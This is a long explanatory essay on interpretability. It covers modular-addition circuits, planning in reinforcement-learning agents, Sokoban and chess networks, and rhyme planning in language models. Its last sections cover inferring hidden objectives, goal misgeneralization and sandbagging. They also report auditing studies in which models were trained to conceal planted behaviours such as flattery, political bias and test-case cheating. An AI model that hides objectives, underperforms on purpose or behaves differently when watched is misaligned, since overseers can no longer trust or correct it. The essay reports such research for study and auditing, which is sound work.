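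In December 2025, the same group challenged the result directly in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one called a Clock and one a Pizza. They looked at the hidden units just after attention, where the two procedures should differ most, and grouped the units by frequency. In a Clock, the values these units receive should depend only on a + b, so all 3,481 pairs should fall on 59 points around a circle. In a Pizza, they should fill a disc, because pairs with the same sum have midpoints at different distances from the centre. Both networks had the disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each.

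A short calculation explains the disc. The value that a typical unit receives, before its non-linear step, is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are shifts that the unit has learned. If the two shifts are equal, this is

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin φ.

The unit then depends on a and b only through the sum of their points, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. If the shifts are unrelated, the group of units keeps a and b separate, as four coordinates. Neither case gives the Clock's circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

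Hundreds of new networks were trained to see how common equal shifts are. In networks with constant or trainable attention, most units responded most strongly when a and b were about equal, as expected if the shifts are equal. In networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without attention, the units' peak responses were spread widely. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the distributions for the two kinds of attention network were 0.03 apart, and each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from the distribution for the side-by-side networks.

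The downloaded Clock network also showed the pattern that was supposed to identify a Pizza network. Its units were most active when a and b were close and less active when they were further apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that the logits also depend on the difference between a and b.

However, the two kinds of attention network differ in some respects. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong and colleagues' measures for their new networks, using every combination of a, b and c instead of a random sample of 100. The scores overlapped, so neither measure could always identify the kind of attention. But gradient symmetricity still separated the two kinds fairly well, with a distance of 0.78, which the paper's table labels "very strong". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the two are very close under all metrics. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also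 report that, with trainable attention, a few units respond partly to a + b itself, as they would in a Clock. They think that attention acts as a weak extra non-linear step. The evidence therefore fits networks that mostly share a procedure but differ in degree better than it fits identical networks.

### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued more broadly for a single algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

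A network's circles can narrow down the answer in a similar way. At each frequency, a unit is active for a set of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Different circles put different numbers close together, so with enough circles, only the right answer fits them all. Because 59 is prime, the sets are not exact remainder classes, so McCracken and colleagues call the algorithm the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

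The number of frequencies needed for one answer to score clearly above the rest provably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number that networks learned followed a logarithmic curve for the Clock and Pizza designs and for networks without attention. Networks without attention also kept their full accuracy over a wide range of training settings when their units were replaced with fitted sine waves. In transformers, this simple form fitted the first layer well, but later layers also needed terms that depend on a + b.

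McCracken and colleagues compare this shared algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could be very different implementations of it. The later work on geometry goes further and denies that the networks differ in this way.

### The debate since then

Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, and later papers disagree. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) still describes Clock and Pizza as qualitatively different mechanisms, but it studies what a single unit learns and cites the distinction as background without testing it.

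He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how networks that add the two input points find the answer. Each hidden unit uses one frequency. If its input weights follow a cosine wave with shift φ, its output weights follow one with shift 2φ, which doubles the half-angle. Each unit's signal is noisy, but the shifts are spread evenly round the circle, so the noise cancels when the network sums many units.

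Their theory uses units that square their input, for which the total can be worked out exactly. At each frequency, the logit for c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Pizza formula with its first factor squared, so the correct logit again shrinks as the numbers move apart. Expanding the product gives

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c)).

The last two terms raise the logits of wrong answers. For 5 + 8, a network that uses all frequencies equally gives 13 the highest logit but also has peaks half as high at 10 and 16. A perfect Clock has no such peaks, because its logits depend only on a + b − c. An auditor who can read the logits could therefore check which wrong answers have the next-highest logits. This account does not settle the debate about attention, because the networks it describes have no attention.

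### Disagreeing about facts and about definitions

Part of the Clock and Pizza dispute is factual. Zhong and colleagues described a network that adds angles before its hidden units act, but the disc in the downloaded network is good evidence that it mostly doesn't do this. Their two example networks scored 0.17 and 0.85 on distance irrelevance. The disc and these scores are compatible if trainable attention weakens the Pizza pattern without replacing it.

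The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues define a Pizza by its pattern of logits, explicitly not by its circuit, because any symmetric combination of the two input points leads to the same dependence on their difference. In a workshop abstract, *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues instead infer that the two example networks are equivalent from the shape of their representations. McCracken and colleagues look for a shared general plan. The two networks are different by the first standard and the same by the other two. More data of the same kind would not resolve this, because the answer depends on the level of detail at which the networks are compared.

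An auditor could instead run a network on 5 + 5 and replace only the activations that carry the k = 1 circle with those from 49 + 20. Both questions give 10, but the two numbers being added are equal in the first and almost opposite each other on the circle in the second. In a Clock, those activations are the same for both questions, so the logits should not change. In a Pizza, that circle's contribution to the correct logit should fall from 1 to 0.03. A network between the two should show a smaller drop, which the auditor could report without labelling the network a Clock or a Pizza.

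The permutation study avoided much of this trouble because Li and colleagues stated in advance what each procedure predicts for each method. The types also make different mistakes on long series, so the distinction matters to anyone who relies on the answers. The distinction still depends on the level of description, since someone could call both types "combining blocks" and treat parity as a detail.

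An intact modular addition network gives correct answers whether it is labelled a Clock or a Pizza. The label could matter if the network were damaged or compressed. An engineer who removed some of the circles would expect a Pizza to fail first on pairs of numbers nearly opposite on the remaining circles, and a Clock to have no such weakness.

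## Telling planning from stored habits

A planner and a habit learner can start to choose differently as soon as their surroundings change, unlike a Clock and a Pizza. A planner works out where each available action would probably lead and picks the one with the best outcome. A habit learner stores a value for each action, based on the rewards that action has brought before, and picks the action with the highest value. In reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), researchers call the planner "model-based", because it uses a model of its environment, and the habit learner "model-free".

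### Three learners in a maze

A maze starts with a choice between a left room and a right room. The left room leads to chest A, which holds 10 coins. The right room has two doors. The first leads to chest B, which holds 4 coins, and the second to chest C, which holds 1.

After enough training, a habit learner has stored a value of 10 for going left and 4 for going right. A planner has stored the map and the contents of the chests. At the start of each run, it traces the routes and finds 10 coins on the left and at most 4 on the right. Both learners always go left, so watching more runs through the same maze would never show which is which.

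A third kind of learner stores how often it expects to visit each later place, which is its successor representation, and separately what each place is worth. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the expected visits to place s′ after starting from s as

M(s, s′) = E[Σ_t γ^t × I(s_t = s′)],

where E means the average over possible journeys, I is 1 if the learner is at s′ at time t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount that makes later visits count for less. The value of s is the sum of M(s, s′) times the reward at s′, over all places. With no discount, going left is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 10, and going right is worth 0 × 10 + 1 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 4. This learner goes left too, without tracing any route.

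To separate the three, an experimenter changes the maze and lets the learner discover the change without passing through the start. For example, the experimenter puts the learner directly in the left room, where it finds that chest A now holds only 2 coins. The experimenter then returns the learner to the start and tests which way it goes first. The table shows that choice, with the values of left and right in brackets.

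| What changes | Planner | Habit learner | Successor-representation learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Left (10, 4) | Left (10, 4) | Left (10, 4) |
| Chest A drops to 2 coins | Right (2, 4) | Left (10, 4) | Right (2, 4) |
| The paths to chests A and B swap | Right (4, 10) | Left (10, 4) | Left (10, 4) |
| Chest C rises to 20 coins | Right (10, 20) | Left (10, 4) | Left (10, 4) |

The successor-representation learner adapts when the reward in chest A drops, because it only has to replace 10 with 2 in its sum. It fails when the paths swap, because its stored predictions still have the left room leading to chest A. It also fails when chest C improves, although only a reward has changed. Its predictions from the start state still include no visits to chest C, because it used to pick chest B in the right room.

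Only the first choice is informative. Suppose a habit learner moves its stored value halfway towards each new result. After chest A drops to 2 coins, its value for going left falls from 10 to 6, then 4, then 3, so after three trips to A it will go right as well.

A habit learner could pass the test even on its first choice if it had a break beforehand. During the break, it could replay old trips in memory, combine them with the new discovery, and update its stored value for going left. It would then only look up that value when choosing. An immediate shift therefore shows that the learner has connected the new fact to the earlier choice, but not when it did so. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* used a reward change of this kind to study such replay in 24 people.

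### What people do after a change

Momennejad and colleagues tested people on changes like these. In their first experiment, 58 people watched sequences of pictures that led to rewards, then rated which starting picture they preferred. They clearly adjusted their ratings after both kinds of change, but they adjusted less and took longer to respond after a change of path than after a change of reward.

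In a second experiment, people moved through the rooms of a castle, and there was an added condition like the one with chest C. More people changed their first move after a simple change of reward than in either of the other two conditions, which did not differ significantly from each other. A pure planner should handle all three changes equally well, and a pure successor-representation learner should fail two of them completely. People's performance fell between these predictions, and a mixture of the two strategies fitted their choices best.

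A planner that learns about rewards faster than about paths would also do worse when paths change. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* reports a similar task with 130 low-risk drinkers and simulates such a planner, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for paths. The chest C condition helps rule out this explanation because no path changes there. If slow learning about paths were the whole problem, people in the castle should have done about as well in that condition as with a simple change of reward.

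### Habits that look like planning

A revaluation test of this kind gives one informative choice per change. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that tests for planning throughout. A person first chooses between symbols A and B. A leads to room a 70% of the time and to room b 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. In either room, the person chooses between two more symbols, each with its own slowly drifting chance of paying money.

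The most useful trials are those in which the first choice has its rarer result. Suppose both rooms have a value of 0.5, and the person chooses A, ends up in room b and wins. A habit learner raises its value for A and tends to choose A again. A planner raises its value for room b, say to 0.6, and works out the values of the symbols again:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53,

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

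It therefore switches to B, the symbol that usually leads to the room where it won.

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people about 200 trials each. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from habit, but the effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual room, which suggests planning. In a model that mixes the two, the median weights were 61% for habit and 39% for planning.

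The task gives people little reason to plan, since simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found that planning does not improve performance. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) found the same in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, where a simulated planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and a habit learner on 55.8%. They therefore studied a simpler version that might suit animals, with more predictable results. Each symbol leads to its usual room 80% of the time. One room gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. Here the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the habit learner on 59.4%.

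But the simpler version made even the ordinary habit learner look like a planner in the standard analysis. When the learner picks the better symbol, it usually prefers that symbol strongly, so it is likely to pick it again. Picking the better symbol also leads to more wins in the usual room and more losses in the unusual one. These results therefore tend to come before a repeated choice, as they would for a planner, even though the learner ignores which room it reached. Akam and colleagues removed this false sign of planning by including in the analysis whether each choice was the better one.

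That correction does not work against more sophisticated habits. One simulated learner, which Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue", follows four rules that it could learn from experience:

- After a win in room a, choose A.
- After a win in room b, choose B.
- After a loss in room a, choose B.
- After a loss in room b, choose A.

If this learner chooses A, ends up in room b and wins, it switches to B, as a planner would, but without computing where B leads. Its choice depends only on the last trial, so an analysis of several past trials can distinguish it from a planner.

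The "latent-state" learner is much harder to detect. It estimates which room is currently the good one and has a fixed habit for each case. If it starts out undecided, one win in room a raises its probability that a is the good room to 0.8. A second win raises it to

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94,

ignoring the small chance that the rooms have swapped in between. Older trials gradually lose influence, as they do for a planner, and the two win about equally often. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish them by fitting both models to the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each learner. A person typically does about 200 trials.

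Akam and colleagues doubt that such habits explain most of the results from people, who usually hear the rules in advance and do not practise for long. The problem is more serious for extensively trained animals. The researchers suggest limiting training, recording brain activity, or redesigning the task so that the links between symbols and rooms occasionally reverse. After a reversal, A usually leads to room b, so the habit "after a win in room a, choose A" usually leads to the wrong room, whereas a planner only has to update its map. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task with this design.

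Reversals make planning harder to imitate, but not impossible. There are now four situations, depending on which room is good and which way the links run, and a learner could still have a fixed habit for each one.

An auditor faces a similar difficulty with a trained network. The network's weights are usually fixed during a test, so the auditor has to describe the change in the input, and the network may have seen similar inputs in training. Suppose the assistant, which has never deleted backup files, deletes them once the auditor says a second copy exists. It may have worked out that nothing would be lost, or it may have learned that deletion is acceptable whenever a request mentions a second copy. A rat that has never found less food than usual in a familiar place is easier to interpret, because it has had no chance to learn a response to that change.

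### Extra thinking steps in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by trial and error, without giving them a simulator or a search procedure. Engineers call this model-free training, but the term only describes how the network learned, so the trained network might still plan.

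The best-known design by Guez and colleagues has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before every move. It solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. When the researchers made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, the networks solved about 5% more of those levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve when made to wait.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour: coping with new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. By that definition the networks plan. But extra time might also help a network that applies learned rules of thumb, because it may need several rounds of computation to spread information across the board. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show what the network computes in the extra time.

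Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter definition, under which a planner must form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence what it does. They trained one set of linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction, and a second set to predict how the player would move. Both sets did far better than probes given only the board, so they were not simply solving the puzzle themselves.

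Together, the predictions for all the squares often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. They also became more accurate while the network waited, which helps explain the gain Guez and colleagues had found. Early in training, versions of the network whose routes were easier to read also gained more from waiting.

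To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels that can be solved by a short route, which the network normally takes, or a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its direction for the first step of the long route to the activations at that step. The table shows how often the network then took the long route, compared with adding random directions of similar size.

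| Route changed | Directions added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player's | From probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions' success rate varied widely and was surprisingly high in some cases, so the comparison with them matters more than the raw percentages. The difference is clearest for boxes in layer 3, at 80.6% against 4.1% for the random directions.

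### From readable routes to a working mechanism

The levels in that test were simple and handmade. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on a network of the same design, using 24,000 situations from difficult standard levels. A probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps ahead. Changing what that probe read altered the box's movement as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% when counting a success in any direction that did not obviously ruin the level. For the player's movements, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%, although that probe also predicted fairly well. An auditor who looked only at prediction would have greatly overestimated how much the network relies on what the player-movement probe reads.

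Taufeeque and colleagues also studied why the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Most of these circles seem to give the network time to work out its route. During them, its plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step on their accuracy score, compared with 0.60 at matching times in other games. Making the network wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles.

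They found no sign that the network scores each plan and picks the highest-scoring one, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this sense. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found how routes compete. The network's activations form grids that match the board, and particular grids stand for particular directions. A high activation in a "right" grid means the network plans to push a box right from that square. The weights between grids extend a route one square at a time, and walls produce negative activations that spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes from the same square compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

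Intervening on these grids also worked better than intervening along the probes' directions. Changing the grids redirected the network 86.3% of the time for boxes and 53.2% for the player, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the probes. The probes had also put weight on activations that only correlated with the plan. In a separate test, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory that the network carries from one step to the next. Erasing it from the 59 grids that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 lowered the share by 10.5%. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen route grids still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of grids does not explain the difference.

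This is strong evidence against a stored habit, because the network builds a route for the current level and removes parts that would not work. It is still an unusual planner, since it does not compare the total lengths of routes. It tends to take the shorter route because that route connects to the target first, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make it take the longer one.

### Look-ahead in chess

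Chess programs usually search through possible moves explicitly. Leela Chess Zero combines this search with a neural network, but the network can also choose a move by itself in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network considers later moves during that pass. One cannot tell from a strong move alone, because the network might have chosen it by recognising a familiar pattern of pieces.

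In the chosen puzzles, the best move makes sense only in light of the moves that follow. In patching experiments, activations on the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Some attention heads carried information from those squares to the squares of earlier moves. A probe also predicted the network's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line of play.

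Jenner and colleagues note that they followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends strongly on the position. Both studies concern particular kinds of position, so they don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

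Wrong moves can also be misleading, because the network may have looked ahead correctly before making them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final choice. Repeating the tests by Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles suggested that the look-ahead still works, but learned preferences for certain moves override it. An auditor who judged the network by its moves alone would underestimate what it can work out.

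### Planning a rhyme

Rhymes are a good test of whether a language model plans beyond the next token, because a line has to lead naturally to its last word. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Since the words before the rhyme changed as well, the model was using the intended ending to shape the line.

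*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvises on a poem task on which Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. Both models write valid poems, so the finished poems don't reveal this difference. The paper counts a model as planning if it represents a later token in advance and that representation influences the tokens leading up to it. On programming tasks, Gemma-2-2B planned some answers and improvised others, with no clear rule for which. It sometimes planned towards a wrong answer, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model did not plan.

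Later papers disagree about how common planned rhymes are. *What's the plan?* (2026) found evidence of them in 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested larger models from three families. Probes could read the coming rhyme well at the end of the first line, and much less well once the second line had begun. But interventions at the line break showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information there. The other models may look back at the first line when they reach the rhyme, which would give the same poem without an early plan.

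Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a plan. *What's the plan?* looks for a group of words that rhyme, while *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* looks for a particular later token. A model could prepare for a rhyme sound without having chosen a word. Where researchers intervene also matters, because a model that does not use the information at the line break might still use it a few tokens later.

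The choice between "a" and "an" offers a simpler test. When a model writes "an" before "accountant", it may already represent the noun internally, or it may have picked "an" because that word often follows similar text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes by changing the internal features that represent the expected noun. The larger models planned the noun more often, and they used the less common "an" in nearly all the cases that called for it. But the models seldom planned rhymes far ahead.

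The same test failed in Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" depends on the gender of the noun. The models produced the less common article in at most 60% of the cases that required it, and changing the features had little effect. Few features for the expected noun were active, possibly because Qwen-3 is weak in languages other than English and Chinese. The failure is therefore only weak evidence about how a model fluent in Spanish would choose articles.

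## Detecting hidden objectives behind identical behaviour

An auditor who has shown that a network plans may still not know what it is planning for. The network's choices depend both on how it scores possible actions and on how it turns those scores into a decision, but an observer sees only the decision.

Suppose one assistant gives refusing to delete backup files a score of 5 and deleting them a score of 2, and takes the action with the highest score. Another gives refusing −5 and deleting −2, and takes the action with the lowest score, so both refuse. If the second assistant's scores are always the negatives of the first's, the two will act alike in every situation, even though one has a reward function R (the rule that assigns the scores) and the other has −R.

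### Why simplicity does not identify the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result about inferring what people want from what they do. A person's policy, π, is the full list of what they would do in every situation. A planner, p, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so that

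p(R) = π.

The planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, includes the person's biases and mistakes as well as their skill. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. So even someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function.

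This would be a serious problem for a machine that has to act on the person's behalf. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. But three absurd explanations of any policy are among the simplest:

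- Every action has a reward of 0, and the person just follows π.
- Whatever π does has a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and the person takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Whatever π does has a reward of −1 and everything else 0, and the person takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

To see why, take the shortest program that describes a planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour. A few extra lines can apply the planner to the reward function to get π, then build any of the three absurd explanations from π. Each is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest explanation.

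The explanation that most people would accept is probably much longer, because it has to specify how far the person falls short of their own goals. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation would have to separate this bias from what each person really wanted, for each product. Even then, the explanation with the opposite reward function, (−p, −R), would be about equally simple, since it only adds two minus signs.

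The argument has two weak points. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages in which those few extra lines are short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is long, though they support this with examples.

One objection is that people constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data. One attempt they mention starts with a planner that is nearly rational but makes random mistakes, then adapts it to the systematic mistakes in the data.

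An auditor of a neural network can also look inside it. The three absurd explanations describe different procedures from a planner that works out consequences, so interventions may distinguish them from it. R and −R are harder to tell apart. If a network stores −5 and −2 and picks the lower number, we could equally say it stores 5 and 2 with the sign reversed, much as Braun and colleagues could rescale hidden activations without changing the output.

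This last ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting behaviour, since both descriptions predict the same action every time. It matters if the planner changes while the reward function stays the same. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and choosing terrible moves, or trying to lose and choosing well. Teaching the player to pursue their goal more effectively would help them win if that was their aim, but would make them lose faster if they were trying to lose. A developer who makes a model more capable could be similarly unsure how its behaviour will change.

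### Objectives that differ only on new inputs

Some ambiguities about a competent agent's objective disappear once an observer has seen the agent in enough different environments. In practice, auditors can do the most about these ambiguities.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same moves. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the networks usually ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles, so they had kept their skill but were using it to pursue something other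 than the coin.

To describe this formally, Langosco and colleagues use Bayes' rule,

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R),

where τ is the observed behaviour and R a possible objective. Suppose an agent that wants the coin misses a displaced one 5% of the time, an agent that only goes right misses it 45% of the time, and the two objectives are equally likely at first. After one missed coin, the odds are 45 to 5, or 9 to 1, in favour of "go right". After two, they are 81 to 1. If the coin is at the end of the level, both agents reach it equally often and the odds stay the same, even after a million levels.

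An agent can also collect coins by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent kept moving right rather than seeking out the coin, and the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Moving the coin does not distinguish an agent that goes right from one that heads for the wall at the end of the level, since both would run past the coin. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured "go right". They also found that the part of the network that chooses moves had learned a direction, while the part that predicts future reward had learned to value a location. The network may therefore have more than one objective.

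Similar things happened in other games. A network that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem (89% of 102 cases), although its training had not favoured colour over shape. In another game, only opening chests earned a reward, but each chest needed a key. A network trained on levels where keys were scarce was tested on levels where they were plentiful. It tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

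More varied training can largely prevent the mistake. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

These researchers knew which two objectives to tell apart because the game contains few things an agent could pursue. A language model could have far more objectives, and the auditor may never think of the right one.

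### What errors and response times might reveal

A model's mistakes could reveal its objective. If its objective is to withhold a certain kind of help, it might fail when users ask for that help but correctly answer other questions of the same difficulty.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a failure of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 two-option questions in a set. When the researchers added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129).

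The drop shows that the statement caused the failures. But guessing would give about the same score as the model's 48.1% (62 correct answers), so an auditor who looked only at the answers could not tell whether the model had lost track of the right option or was suppressing it about half the time. A model could hardly score 0% without identifying the right option. Even 45 correct answers would be suspicious, since guessing produces a score that low less than once in a thousand attempts.

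In the model's activations, features that respond to harm interacted with a feature linked to refusal, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%, so the model could still find most of the answers. The mechanism looks more like a learned reflex than a calculation about what the user might do, so selective failure is not by itself evidence of a hidden objective.

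There may also be a more innocent explanation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a similar test in which a user who claims to be building a weapon asks biology questions and requests single-letter answers. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that intended to deceive the user would presumably not have added the explanation. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still following the instruction to reply with a letter.

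Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that in auditing exercises by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, auditors with access only to the models' inputs and outputs could not identify which ones sandbagged.

Response time might help when two objectives conflict. An auditor could vary whether deleting the backup files would help the assistant with its task and whether somebody is watching. If the assistant has a fixed habit of refusing, the length of its reasoning should vary little across these requests. If it weighs finishing the task against being caught, its reasoning should be longer when deletion would help and somebody is watching.

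There is little direct evidence that this works. The studies of reasoning length described earlier varied question difficulty, not whether a hidden objective conflicted with the task. An assistant with no hidden objective might also write more when deletion would help, because there is more to consider.

### Planting objectives for auditors to find

To score an audit, researchers must know the right answer, so they plant an objective in a model and ask auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and trained it to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the objective without knowing it in advance.

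Marks and colleagues introduced several techniques, one of which has the model write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. The model had learned not to reveal its hidden objective when answering as the assistant, but this training might not cover what it writes in another role.

Human teams are hard to recruit, and they cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it many more models to investigate. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not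 to confess.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows the results for some of the tools, each of which the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
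| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Without a helper model to write varied prompts, they were no better than ordinary chat, mainly because the agent seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the investigations where raw text completion was available, the agent never used it.

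The agent's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of cases on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then been trained to answer without revealing it. The average was only 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and whose later training also penalised confessions. No tool raised the success rate on that group by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat on the easiest group, but on average they lowered the agent's success rate on models trained with the penalty.

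The activations may still have contained evidence of the planted behaviours. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. A tool that splits activations into features gave a useful clue by finding a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. The auditing agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The benchmark measures what a particular agent did with its tools, so a more capable agent might learn more from the same evidence.

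The honesty tool did harm for another reason. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A confession after such an intervention is therefore weak evidence of a hidden objective.

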